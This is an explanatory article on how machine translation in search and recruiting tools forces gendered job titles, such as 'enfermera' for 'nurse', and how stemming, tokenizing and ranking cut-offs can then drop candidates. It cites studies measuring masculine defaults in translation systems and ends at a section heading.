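# How machine translation inside search and hiring systems can exclude candidates by gender

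## How a translated search term can exclude people

Some search engines and hiring tools include machine translation (MT), software that translates text automatically, so that people can search in one language through documents written in another. The English word "nurse" applies to anyone, but Spanish uses "enfermero" for a man and "enfermera" for a woman. Software that translates "nurse" into a single Spanish word must therefore use a gendered form, even though the searcher didn't specify a gender. Suppose a recruiter searches for "nurse" in a database of Spanish professional profiles, and the system translates it as "enfermera". The men in the database have written "enfermero", so if the system matches words exactly, the results include only women, and the recruiter may not realize that male nurses are missing.

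Eva Vanmassenhove, then a doctoral student working on machine translation at Dublin City University, raised this possibility in an interview with Slator, a language-industry news outlet, in December 2018 or January 2019. Google had just announced that Google Translate would give both feminine and masculine translations of single English words such as "surgeon" in four Romance languages. Vanmassenhove thought the change too narrow, because in French and Spanish "I am a nurse" would still come out feminine and "I am a surgeon" masculine. In Spanish, adding "beautiful" to the surgeon sentence made it feminine, even though "I am beautiful" on its own came out masculine.

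Vanmassenhove then asked Slator's readers to imagine a search engine or selection algorithm with an MT system inside it, and questioned how anyone could be sure that it was not "eliminating many perfectly good candidates or hits" because a neutral term had been translated as a male or female one. The scenario was hypothetical, and the article names no search engine or employer where this had happened.

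Translation software and search indexes are each well understood, but researchers have mostly studied them separately. In *A decade of gender bias in machine translation*, Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues (2025) reviewed 133 papers on gender in automatic translation. They found that 118 worked at the sentence level, and they criticize the field for having little grounding in real use. There is therefore plenty of evidence that translation software picks a gender, but the claim that this excludes candidates from search results is largely an inference.

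### Why the translator has to choose

In a genderless language such as Finnish, words for people usually don't show gender. A nurse is a "sairaanhoitaja", and "hän" means both "he" and "she". A few words still come in gendered pairs, mostly for family members, such as "sisko" (sister) and "veli" (brother), but occasionally for jobs. Basque, also a genderless language, has "andereño" for a female schoolteacher and "maisu" for a male one, as Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026) point out in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*.

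English is a natural gender language. "Nurse" is a gender-neutral term because it refers to a person without marking gender, but the pronouns "he" and "she" do mark it. Some linguists dislike the label "natural gender". *Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues, 2021) uses "notional gender" instead, to keep grammar separate from biology. *ConGA* (2026), a set of guidelines for annotating gender in translations, reports the argument for that choice, which is that English pronouns reflect a culture's ideas about sex and gender, and only partly a person's body.

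In Spanish, French and German, every noun has a grammatical gender, which is masculine or feminine (or neuter in German). For nouns that denote people, it usually matches the person's gender. The Spanish words for "nurse", "enfermero" and "enfermera", are therefore masculine and feminine, and the articles and adjectives used with them must agree. The 2021 survey by Savoldi and colleagues illustrates how languages differ with the Turkish sentence "O iyi bir arkadaş", which doesn't mark gender. The English translation must use "He" or "She" ("He/She is a good friend"), while Spanish marks gender on the pronoun, article, adjective and noun. *FairTranslate* (2025), a dataset for testing English-French translation, describes two functions of grammatical gender in French. It links the words in a sentence through agreement, and in nouns for people it helps to convey the person's gender identity.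 A job title translated into one of these languages therefore also says something about the person's gender.

Linguists described this problem long before it appeared in software. In *On Linguistic Aspects of Translation* (1959), Roman Jakobson observed that nobody can accurately translate the English sentence "I hired a worker" into Russian without more information. The Russian verb form depends on whether the hiring was completed, and the noun depends on whether the worker was a man or a woman. An English speaker may find the question about the worker's gender irrelevant or indiscreet, but the Russian sentence requires an answer. Jakobson wrote that languages differ in "what they must convey". He also noted that a translator can offer both possibilities and let the listener decide, though this makes the sentence clumsier.

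MT systems that return one translation make a forced gender choice, selecting one gendered form where the source gives no gender. They produce whichever form their training data make most probable. Context would help, as Jakobson noted that the richer the context of a message, the less a translation loses. But a search term provides very little context because it is often a single noun, with no name or pronoun beside it.

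Whether a translated job title excludes people depends largely on the direction of translation. *Translate With Care* (2025) describes how translating from a genderless language into English requires decisions about gender that the source may not contain. The 2025 review by Savoldi and colleagues reports that in February 2025 both DeepL and Google Translate turned two Finnish sentences with the gender-neutral pronoun "hän" into "He is a doctor. She is a nurse." Translating from Finnish into English is still fairly harmless for a search by job title, since "nurse" is as gender-neutral as "sairaanhoitaja". The problem arises when a term is translated from Finnish or English into Spanish, French or German, where the title itself changes with gender. Vanmassenhove made much the same point to Slator about English and the Romance languages.

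Translation can change the gender of a search term even when both languages have grammatical gender. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Female historians and male nurses do not exist*, software often translates through a bridge language, usually English, and a Google spokesperson confirmed that the gender of a word such as the feminine term for "nurse" is lost at that stage. The software then has to guess the gender in the target language. A recruiter who deliberately typed the Spanish masculine "enfermero" could end up searching German profiles for female nurses.

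### From the search box to the shortlist

Before anyone searches, a search system reads every document in its collection and builds an index, which lists the documents that contain each word, like the index at the back of a book. When someone enters search words, called the query, the system uses the index to find matching documents and sorts them by a score meant to estimate how well each one fits. The sorted list is the ranking. The cut-off is the rank below which the system discards results or nobody looks at them. It can be a setting, as when the software forwards only the fifty highest-ranked profiles, or the point where a recruiter stops scrolling.

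A plain index of this kind lists "enfermera" and "enfermero" as separate entries, so a query containing only the first word misses profiles that contain only the second. Real systems often match more loosely. A longer query, such as "nurse intensive care Madrid", can still find a man through the other words. Some systems strip word endings before comparing words. Others compare embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and the two Spanish words may have similar embeddings. In these systems a male nurse may still appear in the results but rank lower, and whether the recruiter sees him depends on the cut-off. If only six profiles match, the recruiter reads all six and the lower score makes no difference. If two thousand match and the cut-off is fifty, a slightly lower score can exclude him just as having no match would.

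Nobody involved is well placed to notice the problem. The recruiter sees "nurse" in the search box and a page of profiles, but not the Spanish word used in the search. A recruiter who needed the translation might not have recognised the problem even if the word were shown. The list also looks plausible, since most people expect most nurses to be women. If the translation had failed outright, the page would be empty and somebody would look into it, but this search returns qualified people. Even readers who can see a machine translation may miss its errors because the output is deceptively fluent, as Savoldi and colleagues warn in their 2021 survey.

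The excluded man has even less evidence of the problem. He receives no rejection, and when no one contacts him, he cannot tell whether the cause is a bad translation or a slow month for hiring. An employer that waits for complaints will probably not hear any. Vanmassenhove told Slator that biases of this sort often go unnoticed because neural systems are very good at delivering "what they think we want to see".

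### Misdescribed people and missing people

Writers on bias in software often separate two kinds of harm, following a 2017 keynote by the researcher Kate Crawford. A system does representational harm when it makes a group less visible or attaches a stereotype to it, and allocational harm when it gives or withholds opportunities and resources. In one of the representational examples in the survey by Savoldi and colleagues, somebody searches for scientists who are women or non-binary, and automatically translated pages refer to them with masculine job titles. These scientists appear on the page but are described wrongly, whereas the male nurses' profiles describe them correctly, in their own words, but are never seen by the recruiter.

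Misdescribing a candidate's gender can also cause the candidate to lose an opportunity. Some systems translate the documents instead of the query. If such a system translates English CVs into Spanish, it may turn "nurse" on a man's CV into the feminine "enfermera", and a recruiter who searches for the masculine "enfermero" will miss him.

The literature on translation usually uses "allocational harm" to mean something milder than exclusion. Savoldi and colleagues treat a translation service as a resource in its own right, so a woman who has to spend extra time correcting masculine forms in her translated biography gets a worse service than a man does. *What the Harm?* (2024), a study of people who use such systems, applies the same reasoning. But this woman uses the translator herself and can see and correct its errors, while a nurse whom a database search misses because of a translated term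 never used the translator and has nothing to correct. Vanmassenhove (2024), in *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models*, defines gender bias as a skew that creates representational "and in some cases allocational" harms. Exclusion from a job search, if it really occurs, is a very clear example of allocational harm.

Nursing is a somewhat misleading example, because machine translation mostly favours masculine forms. Murillo and colleagues had fifteen systems, including Google Translate and several large language models, translate Basque sentences about workers of unstated gender into Spanish, and all but one of the systems also translated them into French. Every system favoured masculine forms. Housekeeper was the occupation they most consistently over-assigned to men, in a region where 96.5% of housekeepers are women. Only nurse came out mostly feminine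 across several systems. The study tested translations and no search engine, but if the pattern carries over to search, women would be at a disadvantage in most occupations, and men in a few that people associate with women.

The exclusion of women is less obvious than that of men because the masculine form is the default in Spanish and French. A person who reads "ingeniero" (engineer) in a job advertisement may well take it to include women. A plain index doesn't apply that convention, so it returns the profiles that say "ingeniero", including those of any women who use the masculine title, and leaves out everyone who wrote "ingeniera". A translation can therefore be correct Spanish and still drop most of the women. "Enfermera" (nurse) excludes men more plainly, since the feminine singular has no traditional reading that covers them.

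Whether a translator picks the masculine or the feminine form of a job title, the search can miss people who use neither. For the English word "teacher", Vanmassenhove lists the French masculine "enseignant", the feminine "enseignante", the combined form "enseignant-e", and "le personnel enseignant" (teaching staff), which avoids the choice. Spanish also has newer inclusive forms, which are spellings or words meant to cover all genders, such as "profesore" for a professor. The 2025 review by Savoldi and colleagues found that even strong online translators, including DeepL and Google Translate, could produce gender-inclusive translations only in rare cases. A translated query will therefore seldom contain the word that a non-binary teacher has put on a profile.

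People also use inclusive spellings without meaning to say anything about themselves. For example, a nurse might copy "enfermero/a" into a profile from the heading of a job advertisement. If the search system splits words at punctuation, it indexes the term as "enfermero" and "a", so a search for "enfermero" finds it but a search for "enfermera" does not. If the system keeps "enfermero/a" as a single word, neither search finds it.

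## Find where the system translates and how candidates drop out

Whether a forced gender choice removes candidates from the results depends on where the system translates and how it compares words afterwards. *Bridging Language Gaps* (Goworek, Macmillan-Scott and Özyiğit, 2025) surveys cross-language search systems, from the first processing of the query to the final list. It doesn't cover gender, so the claims here about where gender is added or lost are inferences from how each stage works.

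### Where translation enters the search

The system usually translates the query. Goworek and colleagues explain that this takes less work than translating a whole collection and that the system can do it during the search. The drawback is ambiguity, because short queries give the translator little context. Several studies of web search found that queries average fewer than 2.5 words. Translation can add a gender, as when "nurse" becomes "enfermera", or drop it in the other direction.

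Some older systems avoided choosing one form, largely by accident. They looked up each query word in a bilingual dictionary and searched for every translation it listed, so if the entry for "nurse" included both Spanish forms, they searched for both. Statistical MT, the dominant method from the 1990s to the early 2010s, typically returned a single best translation, and Goworek and colleagues point out that this removed ambiguity that could have helped the search. Neural MT has since replaced it and produces much more fluent text, but fluency is little help in searching an index, and a system that uses only the first translation still searches for one form.

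Other systems translate the documents, usually while building the index. This takes far more computing, but the translator has a whole CV to work with instead of one noun. The extra context helps less with gender, because people seldom call themselves "he" or "she" in their own CVs. In an English CV, the name at the top may be the only clue, and some employers remove names to prevent bias. A single mistranslated word also matters less when the rest of the document can still match, but the job title is the word a recruiter is most likely to search for. A wrong job title in a translated CV affects every search until someone rebuilds the index, whereas a badly translated query affects only one.

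Goworek and colleagues describe two ways of translating through a third language such as English. In the first, which is the bridge translation that AlgorithmWatch described, a query loses its gender in English and the system guesses one in the target language. In the second, the system translates both the query and the profiles into English and compares them there, so most job titles lose their gender on both sides and the system doesn't have to guess one. A vendor who says that a product "works through English" could mean either, but only the first design puts candidates at risk from a guessed gender.

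Many recruiting tools also let the recruiter pick an occupation from a menu. The menu is often based on a classification such as ESCO, the European Union's multilingual list of occupations and skills, which gives each occupation a code. If the profiles carry the same codes, the software can match candidates by code instead of by words. A machine-translated menu might then show the label "Enfermera" for a code that covers all nurses, which would look odd but exclude no one. But if software assigns the codes by comparing each candidate's job title with a translated label, a man who wrote "enfermero" may end up with no code.

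Language models have added another stage. A recruiter may be unable to read the profiles that a cross-language search finds, and Goworek and colleagues describe systems that generate an answer or summary in the searcher's language. Suppose a model summarises the CV of a Finnish "sairaanhoitaja" in English. It will probably need a pronoun after a sentence or two, and if it writes "She has worked in intensive care since 2015", it has added a gender that the CV doesn't contain. The job title on a Spanish CV usually shows the candidate's gender already, so the pronoun adds no new information, but it repeats the gender throughout the English summary.

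A summary is written after the search, so a wrong pronoun in it doesn't remove anyone from the list. The error can affect the search if the system stores the generated text and ranks candidates by it. *Overview of the TalentCLEF 2026* (Gasco, Fabregat and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition for software that ranks CVs against job vacancies, and some entries worked roughly like this. The second-place team had a language model turn every vacancy and CV into a structured record, and based part of its ranking on those records. Another team had a model write a hypothetical document to go with the query, so the search could look for real documents like it. If a model did this in Spanish for "nurse", it would have to write "enfermera" or "enfermero" and make the adjectives agree ("titulada" or "titulado" for "qualified"), so one choice of gender would produce several words of that gender.

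### How matching turns a gendered word into a missing profile

The simplest search matches exact words, so a search for "enfermera" doesn't find "enfermero". BM25, the standard formula for this kind of search, scores a document by how often it contains the query's words, giving rare words more weight. It is decades old but still common. In the TalentCLEF competition, six of the twelve teams whose systems Gasco and colleagues describe used BM25 alongside embeddings.

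Search software often loosens exact matching with stemming, which cuts words down to a common root before comparing them. Snowball's *Spanish stemming algorithm*, part of a widely used open-source collection, removes the final "-o" from "enfermero" and the final "-a" from "enfermera". Both become "enfermer", so a search for either form also finds the other, and searching for "enfermera" no longer excludes men listed as "enfermero".

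A search for "ingeniero" (engineer) still misses every woman who wrote "ingeniera", because the algorithm reduces the two words to different roots. Before it removes final vowels, it removes verb endings, including the "-iera" in "comiera", a past subjunctive of "comer" (to eat). "Ingeniera" has the same ending, so it becomes "ingen", while "ingeniero" loses only its "-o" and becomes "ingenier".

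Apache Lucene's *Light Stemmer for Spanish* avoids this error because it has no rules for verbs. It removes plural endings and a final "-o", "-a" or "-e", so both words for "engineer" become "ingenier". Lucene is the open-source library underneath several popular search engines, including OpenSearch, whose *Spanish analyzer* uses this lighter stemmer. A company that keeps OpenSearch's standard settings therefore gets the better result for Spanish.

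For German, the lighter stemmer is the worse choice. Snowball's *German stemming algorithm* gives "Krankenpfleger" (male nurse) and "Krankenpflegerin" (female nurse) the same stem, but only since version 3.0.0, when the developers added a rule that removes "-erin" and "-erinnen". Older versions treat them as separate words. The new rule doesn't cover feminine titles with other endings, such as "Ingenieurin" (female engineer) or "Ärztin" (female doctor). By default, OpenSearch's *German analyzer* uses a light stemmer that has no rule for the feminine "-in".

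Applying the published rules by hand to some common pairs gives these results:

| Pair | Meaning | Snowball | Light stemmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| enfermero / enfermera | nurse | match | match |
| abogado / abogada | lawyer | match | match |
| ingeniero / ingeniera | engineer | no match | match |
| Krankenpfleger / Krankenpflegerin | nurse | match since version 3.0.0 | no match |
| Ingenieur / Ingenieurin | engineer | no match | no match |
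| Arzt / Ärztin | doctor | no match | no match |
| Krankenpfleger / Krankenschwester | nurse | no match | no match |

No stemmer could match the last pair, because the two words differ in far more than their endings. "Krankenschwester" is the traditional German word for a female nurse, and its second half means "sister". If a translator turns "nurse" into "Krankenschwester", the search misses male nurses however well the stemmer works. The other gaps are partly deliberate. The Snowball developers consider it worse to merge words that don't belong together than to keep related words apart, so they tend to leave difficult cases alone. That is sensible for general text search, where a few extra or missing web pages do little harm.

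A hard filter is harsher than any of this, because it removes every profile that fails a condition, no matter how well the profile fits otherwise. *Search for candidates*, a guide for employers from the Danish public recruitment service Workindenmark, warns that employers who filter by location on the European job portal EURES lose all the candidates who haven't stated where they want to work. A filter on occupation would also remove the man in the earlier example whose title never received a code. His occupation field would be empty, and nobody looking at the results could tell that a translation had caused it.

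In systems that compare embeddings, the wrong gendered form only lowers a candidate's score, but a lower score can exclude the candidate if the system ranks in two passes, as many do. A fast method searches the whole collection, then a slower, more accurate model reorders only the best results, perhaps the first 100. Nine of the twelve TalentCLEF teams had a second pass of some kind. A good language model would very likely recognise that "enfermero" and "enfermera" are the same job, but it can only reorder the profiles that the first pass selects.

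Some systems also widen the query automatically. They treat the first results as relevant, add typical words from them to the query, and search again. Goworek and colleagues note that this technique, pseudo-relevance feedback, is widely used because it needs no input from the searcher. If the first results for "enfermera" all come from women, the added words may include more feminine forms, and the second search would favour women more strongly than the first.

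### How search software splits inclusive spellings

Search software has to split text into words before it can stem or compare them. This matters for inclusive forms because many of them have punctuation in the middle. Elasticsearch, another search engine built on Lucene, has a standard tokenizer that divides text at the word boundaries Unicode defines and removes most punctuation, according to Elastic's *Tokenizer reference*. In the test sentence in Elastic's *Standard tokenizer*, "Brown-Foxes" becomes two words while "dog's" stays whole. The Spanish and German settings in OpenSearch also use a standard tokenizer.

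The Unicode Consortium, which maintains the common standard for digital text, gives nearly every character a default rule for whether it separates words. A slash, asterisk, bracket, @ sign or hyphen separates words, but an underscore does not, nor does a colon, middle dot or full stop between two letters. These rules strongly affect which inclusive spellings a search can find, though nobody designed them with gender in mind.

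Under the default rules, "enfermero/a" therefore splits into "enfermero" and "a". The "a" is also the Spanish word for "to", and it appears in Snowball's *A Spanish stop word list*, a list of words so frequent that search engines usually ignore them. That leaves the masculine form, which a search for "enfermera" finds only with stemming. By contrast, a nurse who writes "enfermera/o" ends up in the index under the feminine form.

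The German "Ingenieur*in" similarly breaks into "Ingenieur" and "in", and "in" is again a very common word that a search engine will probably drop. A search for "Ingenieur" therefore finds the profile, but a search for "Ingenieurin" misses it even with stemming, because neither German stemmer joins the two forms. "Ingenieur:in" and "Ingenieur_in" each stay in one piece, and neither search term matches them. Search engines usually convert everything to lower case, which makes an older inclusive spelling, "IngenieurIn", identical to the feminine "Ingenieurin", so a search for the feminine form finds it and a search for the masculine form misses it.

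The colon is the least predictable of these characters. Unicode keeps words with a colon whole mainly because Swedish uses colons inside some words. Edberg (2022), drawing on experience at Apple, proposed in a Unicode ticket that the colon should separate words in every language except Swedish and Finnish, because in most other text it stands between a label and a value, as in "user:name". The ticket mentions gender-neutral German only in passing. It is marked "Fixed", but Unicode still keeps the colon inside words in its general rules and advises developers to use language-specific rules where these exist. Two programs that both follow Unicode may therefore handle "Ingenieur:in" differently, and the only safe way to find out is to test the software. In OpenSearch, the test takes a minute with the "analyze" command, which shows how it divides any text.

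French has the same problem in a milder form. The hyphenated "enseignant-e" (teacher) splits into the masculine word and a stray "e". With a middle dot, "enseignant·e" stays whole and matches neither "enseignant" nor "enseignante" exactly.

Spanish inclusive forms without punctuation match surprisingly well. Both Spanish stemmers remove a final "-e", so "profesore" becomes "profesor" and matches the masculine and feminine words for "professor". Removing the @ sign from "enfermer@" leaves the correct root, "enfermer", but Snowball then also removes "-er" because it is a Spanish infinitive ending. The resulting "enferm" matches "enfermo" (ill) but not the words for "nurse". The light stemmer leaves "enfermer" unchanged, so it still matches those words.

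### A worked example with 200 nurses

The numbers in this example are invented. A database contains 200 Spanish profiles of nurses who would all suit a vacancy. Of these, 150 have the title "enfermera", 40 have "enfermero", 6 have the inclusive "enfermero/a", and 4 have the neutral "profesional de enfermería" (nursing professional). A recruiter types "nurse", and the system translates it as "enfermera".

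Recall is the share of all suitable candidates that the system returns. The table gives the number of profiles in each group that reach the recruiter, with recall in brackets. In the last two rows the system ranks all 200 profiles, but the recruiter reads only the first 20.

| How the system handles "enfermera" | All 200 | 150 "enfermera" | 40 "enfermero" | 10 inclusive or neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
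| Exact match | 150 (75%) | 150 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
| Stemming | 196 (98%) | 150 (100%) | 40 (100%) | 6 (60%) |
| Other forms demoted past rank 20 | 20 (10%) | 20 (13%) | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
| Form has no effect on rank (average) | 20 (10%) | 15 (10%) | 4 (10%) | 1 (10%) |

With exact matching, overall recall is 75%, which many search engineers would consider respectable, but this average hides recall of 100% for one group and zero for the others. If the translator had chosen "enfermero" instead, the search would have found 46 profiles, from the 40 men and the 6 people who wrote "enfermero/a". Overall recall would then have been 23%, low enough that someone might have noticed the problem. When the translator is forced to choose a gender and picks the majority's, overall recall falls less, so the exclusion is harder to spot.

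Stemming brings recall to 98%, whichever form the translator outputs. The only candidates still missing are the four who wrote "profesional de enfermería", the most natural way to avoid gender in Spanish. They are missed because both Spanish stemmers reduce "enfermería" (nursing) to a different root from "enfermera".

The cut-off at rank 20 is more troubling. A recruiter who reads 20 of 200 suitable profiles sees 10% of them, so overall recall is 10% whether the list contains 20 women or a proportionate mix. Only recall calculated separately for each group would show that, in the first case, no man and no one with an inclusive title had any chance of being read.

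A system can demote candidates this far without being heavily biased against one form. Suppose it combines exact matching with embeddings by reciprocal rank fusion, a method that several TalentCLEF teams used. Each of the two rankings gives a profile 1/(60 + rank) points, where 60 is the usual constant, and the system adds the points. Suppose also that the embeddings ignore gender and correctly rank a male nurse first out of 200 candidates, with the women spread evenly through the rest of the list. He gets 1/61, or about 0.0164 points, and nothing more, because exact matching on "enfermera" doesn't find him. A woman ranked 40th by the embeddings and 30th by exact matching gets 1/100 + 1/90, or about 0.0211, and overtakes him. If both rankings put the women in the same order, 53 of them overtake him and he drops to 54th place.

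The same problem affects engineers, with the genders reversed. In a hypothetical set of 200 suitable profiles, 150 say "ingeniero", 40 "ingeniera", 6 "ingeniero/a" and 4 "profesional de la ingeniería" (engineering professional). The system translates "engineer" as "ingeniero", so exact matching finds 156 profiles, which is 78% overall but none of the 40 women. Snowball's stemmer also finds 156, because it reduces "ingeniera" to "ingen", a different stem from "ingeniero". The light stemmer finds 196. An employer that tested its system only on nurses could conclude that stemming had solved the problem, yet still miss these women in every search for engineers.

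Real profiles are messier than these. A man's CV might mention that he supervised an "enfermera", and an exact search for that word would then find him for the wrong reason. Longer queries can also match on other words. The zeros in the table therefore show what happens when a search can match only on the job title, and the results of a real search would usually fall somewhere between the rows.

### Evidence from systems in use

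No documented case has surfaced in which a deployed search engine or hiring tool excluded candidates because of a gendered translation. This isn't strong evidence that it never happens, since neither the recruiter nor the candidate would normally notice. Public documentation of real products gives Vanmassenhove's scenario limited support, because most of it doesn't describe translating queries or profiles.

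EURES is the obvious place to look because it helps people find work across European borders. According to the European Labour Authority's web page *EURES*, the portal offers 1 million CVs and 3.9 million vacancies. Delano's *Jobseekers' Eures accounts to be deactivated on 31 March* reported that jobseekers would have to use a separate platform, Europass, from April 2025. Workindenmark's March 2026 guide tells employers to choose one or more ESCO job titles. They can also enter a term under "All fields" and select the language of the CVs. The guide doesn't mention machine translation of the search terms or CVs. The European Labour Authority offers automatic translation of its web page, but that doesn't affect how the CV search works.

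If the job titles work through ESCO codes, gender should not affect that part of the search. The free-text box is less safe, even if EURES never translates anything, because a Danish employer looking for nurses in Spain could put "nurse" into an online translator and paste "enfermera" into the box. The forced choice of gender would then happen outside the portal, so no audit of the portal could find it.

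Google Cloud's *Cloud Talent Solution language search support* describes a product for searching job advertisements, so a search could miss jobs rather than people. Google offers the product in every language that its translation service supports. But in the documentation, last updated in July 2026, Google promises only that jobseekers can find jobs in a language when they search in that language. Someone searching in English for work in Madrid may not see Spanish advertisements, but the search doesn't rely on a translated job title.

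Europe Language Jobs, a job board for multilingual candidates, has a simpler system. *How to Best Use CV Search to Find Candidates* (2024) tells employers to enter keywords to search for in profiles and CVs, and to combine them with Boolean operators such as OR. The employer has to supply the right words in the right language. If the board matches keywords exactly, an employer who enters only "enfermera", the feminine Spanish word for nurse, will miss men who use only the masculine "enfermero", whether or not machine translation is involved.

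Commercial recruiting software is harder to judge. Textkernel sells a search and matching tool that works inside SAP SuccessFactors, a large suite of personnel software. Textkernel's *Attract, engage and retain a diverse workforce with AI-powered technology* advertises searching in 23 languages, an "enriched query" in place of keyword search, and automatic shortlisting with one click. It doesn't explain whether a query in one language can find profiles in another, or whether the enrichment involves translation. The tool might compare embeddings or occupation codes and never produce a Spanish job title. Or it might add both gendered forms to the query, which would prevent the problem.

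The recruiting industry is interested in matching candidates across languages. Staff of Avature, which makes recruiting software, helped organise TalentCLEF 2026, where one of the tests matched English vacancies to Spanish CVs. Gasco and colleagues justify the test on the grounds that a company may publish a vacancy in one language while candidates describe their experience in another. However, the CVs were synthetic and the teams entered competition systems, so we can't tell from the results what employers already use.

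The quickest way to check a particular product is to ask the vendor for the query the software sends to the index when a recruiter types "nurse" and the profiles are in Spanish. If the query contains only "enfermera", the next question is which stemmer the index uses.

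## Test which gender the translator chooses

If the query that reaches the index contains only "enfermera", the system has made a forced gender choice for nurses. That one query doesn't show which gender the translator chooses for engineers or cashiers, or whether it would choose the same form for nurses tomorrow. To find out, an employer or vendor has to test the translator separately, before looking at search results.

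### How a tendency becomes a rule

A translation model calculates a probability for each possible next word, and the software then picks one. Suppose "nurse" was translated as "enfermera" in 75% of the training examples and "enfermero" in 25%, and the model has learned exactly those proportions. If the text gives no other clue to the nurse's gender, software that always picks the most probable word will never write "enfermero", even though it appeared in a quarter of the examples.

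*How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Farkas and Németh, 2020) calls a translator deterministic if it always uses the same gendered form for an occupation, and probabilistic if it uses each form as often as it fits real workers. In the paper's example, 60% of the people in an occupation are women. Always writing "she" fails to represent the 40% who are men, which counts as 40 error points, and always writing "he" counts as 60. A deterministic translator can't score below 40, so the paper measures bias as the excess error relative to that minimum, which is (60 − 40) / 40 = 0.5 for "he" and 0 for "she". This is fair to a translator that has to pick one form, but too lenient for a search, because a translator with a perfect score of 0 could still leave out 40% of the candidates.

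Dedicated translation models often use beam search, which follows several partial translations at once and returns the most probable complete one it finds. Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2021), in *First the Worst*, note that beam search amplifies a model's demographic biases. Sampling instead picks words at random in proportion to their probability. In an experiment reported in *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (2020), beam search produced "she" in 4% of the places where it belonged, compared with 35% for sampling. For "her" the figures were 2% and 33%.

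Large language models usually sample their words, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. A temperature of T raises the odds between two words to the power 1/T. If the odds in favour of "enfermera" are 3 to 1 at a temperature of 1, they become 9 to 1 (90%) at 0.5 and 243 to 1 (99.6%) at 0.2. At 0 the software always picks the most probable word. A developer who lowers the temperature to get consistent translations therefore also makes the software choose the more probable gender more often.

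### Why one form is more probable

The most basic cause is skewed training data. If the training texts mention more male than female engineers, "ingeniero" will be more probable than "ingeniera". Spanish and French grammar widens the gap, because writers also use the masculine for mixed groups and for people whose gender they don't know. Murillo and colleagues measured a preference for the masculine in translations from Basque, and they give both the higher frequency of masculine forms and their grammatical status as reasons.

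A translator's choice of gender can follow a stereotype or a masculine default. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) describes a stereotype as a tendency to write feminine forms only for jobs that people associate with women. A masculine default produces masculine forms whatever the job. A translator that uses a feminine form for "nurse" and a masculine form for "engineer" could be following a stereotype, but one that also uses a masculine form for "housekeeper" is following the default.

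In April 2020, Farkas and Németh ran sentences about 742 occupations through Google Translate, from Hungarian, which has one pronoun for "he" and "she", into English. The translation used "he" 67% of the time for occupations where most workers in Hungary were women, but used "she" only 14% of the time for mostly male occupations. The researchers also asked Hungarian adults how masculine or feminine 100 of the jobs seemed. The pronouns disagreed with these opinions for 20% of the jobs and with the employment figures for 30%, so the translations matched people's beliefs about jobs somewhat better than they matched actual employment.

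Rare forms can also disappear almost completely. *Lost in Translation* (Vanmassenhove, 2019) suggested that translation systems exaggerate frequent patterns and neglect rarer ones, and that this might be an underlying cause of gender bias. *Machine Translationese* (2021) extends the argument to word endings. A system may not distinguish a synonym, which a writer can do without, from a grammatical variant that the sentence needs. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) describes an experiment in which the French feminine plural "présidentes" disappeared entirely over repeated rounds of training.

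### What translators do when the gender is unknown

*Assumed Identities* (Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single translation isn't necessarily biased when the source leaves the gender open, and that bias shows up in patterns across many translations. For example, "the engineer" can correctly become "el ingeniero", but a translator that always chooses the masculine form for engineers is biased.

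The Basque study compared the genders in its translations with Basque public employment service figures for 78 occupations, and the match was moderate at best. The correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none, was 0.49 for Spanish and 0.42 for French with GPT-5, 0.39 and 0.36 with Google Translate, and only 0.07 and 0.16 with the small open model Llama 3.1 8B. The translations therefore partly reflected who does which job, but with a strong masculine default.

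Murillo and colleagues measured that default with GRAPE, a score that Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues devised. A score of 0 means a form appears as often as the employment figures predict, and 1 means twice as often. Masculine forms of "housekeeper" scored 23.4 in Spanish, or about 24 times as often as predicted. Feminine forms of "nurse" scored only 0.18, or 18% more often than predicted. The newest models in the study, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, date from 2025, so later models may behave differently.

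Two studies of translation from English into Italian found similar rates of masculine translations. Manna and colleagues took sentences about people at work and replaced "he" and "she" with "they", so that nothing indicated a gender. Among the translations where their software could detect a gender, 85.3% of Llama 2's were masculine, as were 85.6% of those from TowerBase, a version of Llama 2 trained further on translation data. The figure fell to 75.2% for TowerInstruct, which its developers had also tuned to follow translation instructions. These models are small by current standards, but the comparison suggests that later training can weaken the masculine default without removing it.

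*ConGA* used more varied sentences, and its annotators marked each person's gender by hand. When the English left the gender open and the Italian expressed one, TowerInstruct chose the masculine in 215 of 250 cases (86%), and an older translation model, mBART, did so in 221 of 250 (88%). TowerInstruct's rate in the other study was 75%. The rate evidently depends on the sentences and settings as well as the model, so an employer can't rely only on a published figure for its translator.

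*FairTranslate* provides indirect evidence for French. The dataset pairs each ambiguous English sentence with a masculine, a feminine and an inclusive French translation, and the researchers scored the output of four language models against all three. The average score on BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases two texts share, was 43.3 against the masculine versions, 38.5 against the feminine and 37.3 against the inclusive. Because the English was identical each time, the gap between the masculine and feminine scores mostly reflects how often the models wrote masculine forms. The same translations scored 90.1 against the masculine versions and 88.9 against the feminine on COMET, which puts more weight on meaning. A vendor that monitors only a score like COMET could easily overlook the gender problem.

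Older results look similar. In *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2018), Prates, Avelar and Lamb used Google Translate in April 2018 to translate sentences meaning "he or she is an engineer" into English, covering 1,019 job titles in 12 languages. The English had a male pronoun in 58.9% of cases, a female one in 11.8% and a neutral one in 15.9%, and the rest had no recognisable pronoun. For science and engineering jobs, the female share was 4.2%. But the study counted English pronouns, which matter little to a search for a job title.

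*Building Bridges* (Lardelli, Attanasio and Lauscher, 2024) translated 115 isolated English nouns that refer to people into German, which is closer to what a search system does. DeepL and GPT-4 each gave 108 masculine forms, and Google Translate gave 107. DeepL's other results were 5 feminine forms, 1 neutral and 1 inclusive. The few feminine results were mostly for jobs such as kindergarten teacher and secretary.

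### When the source already gives the gender

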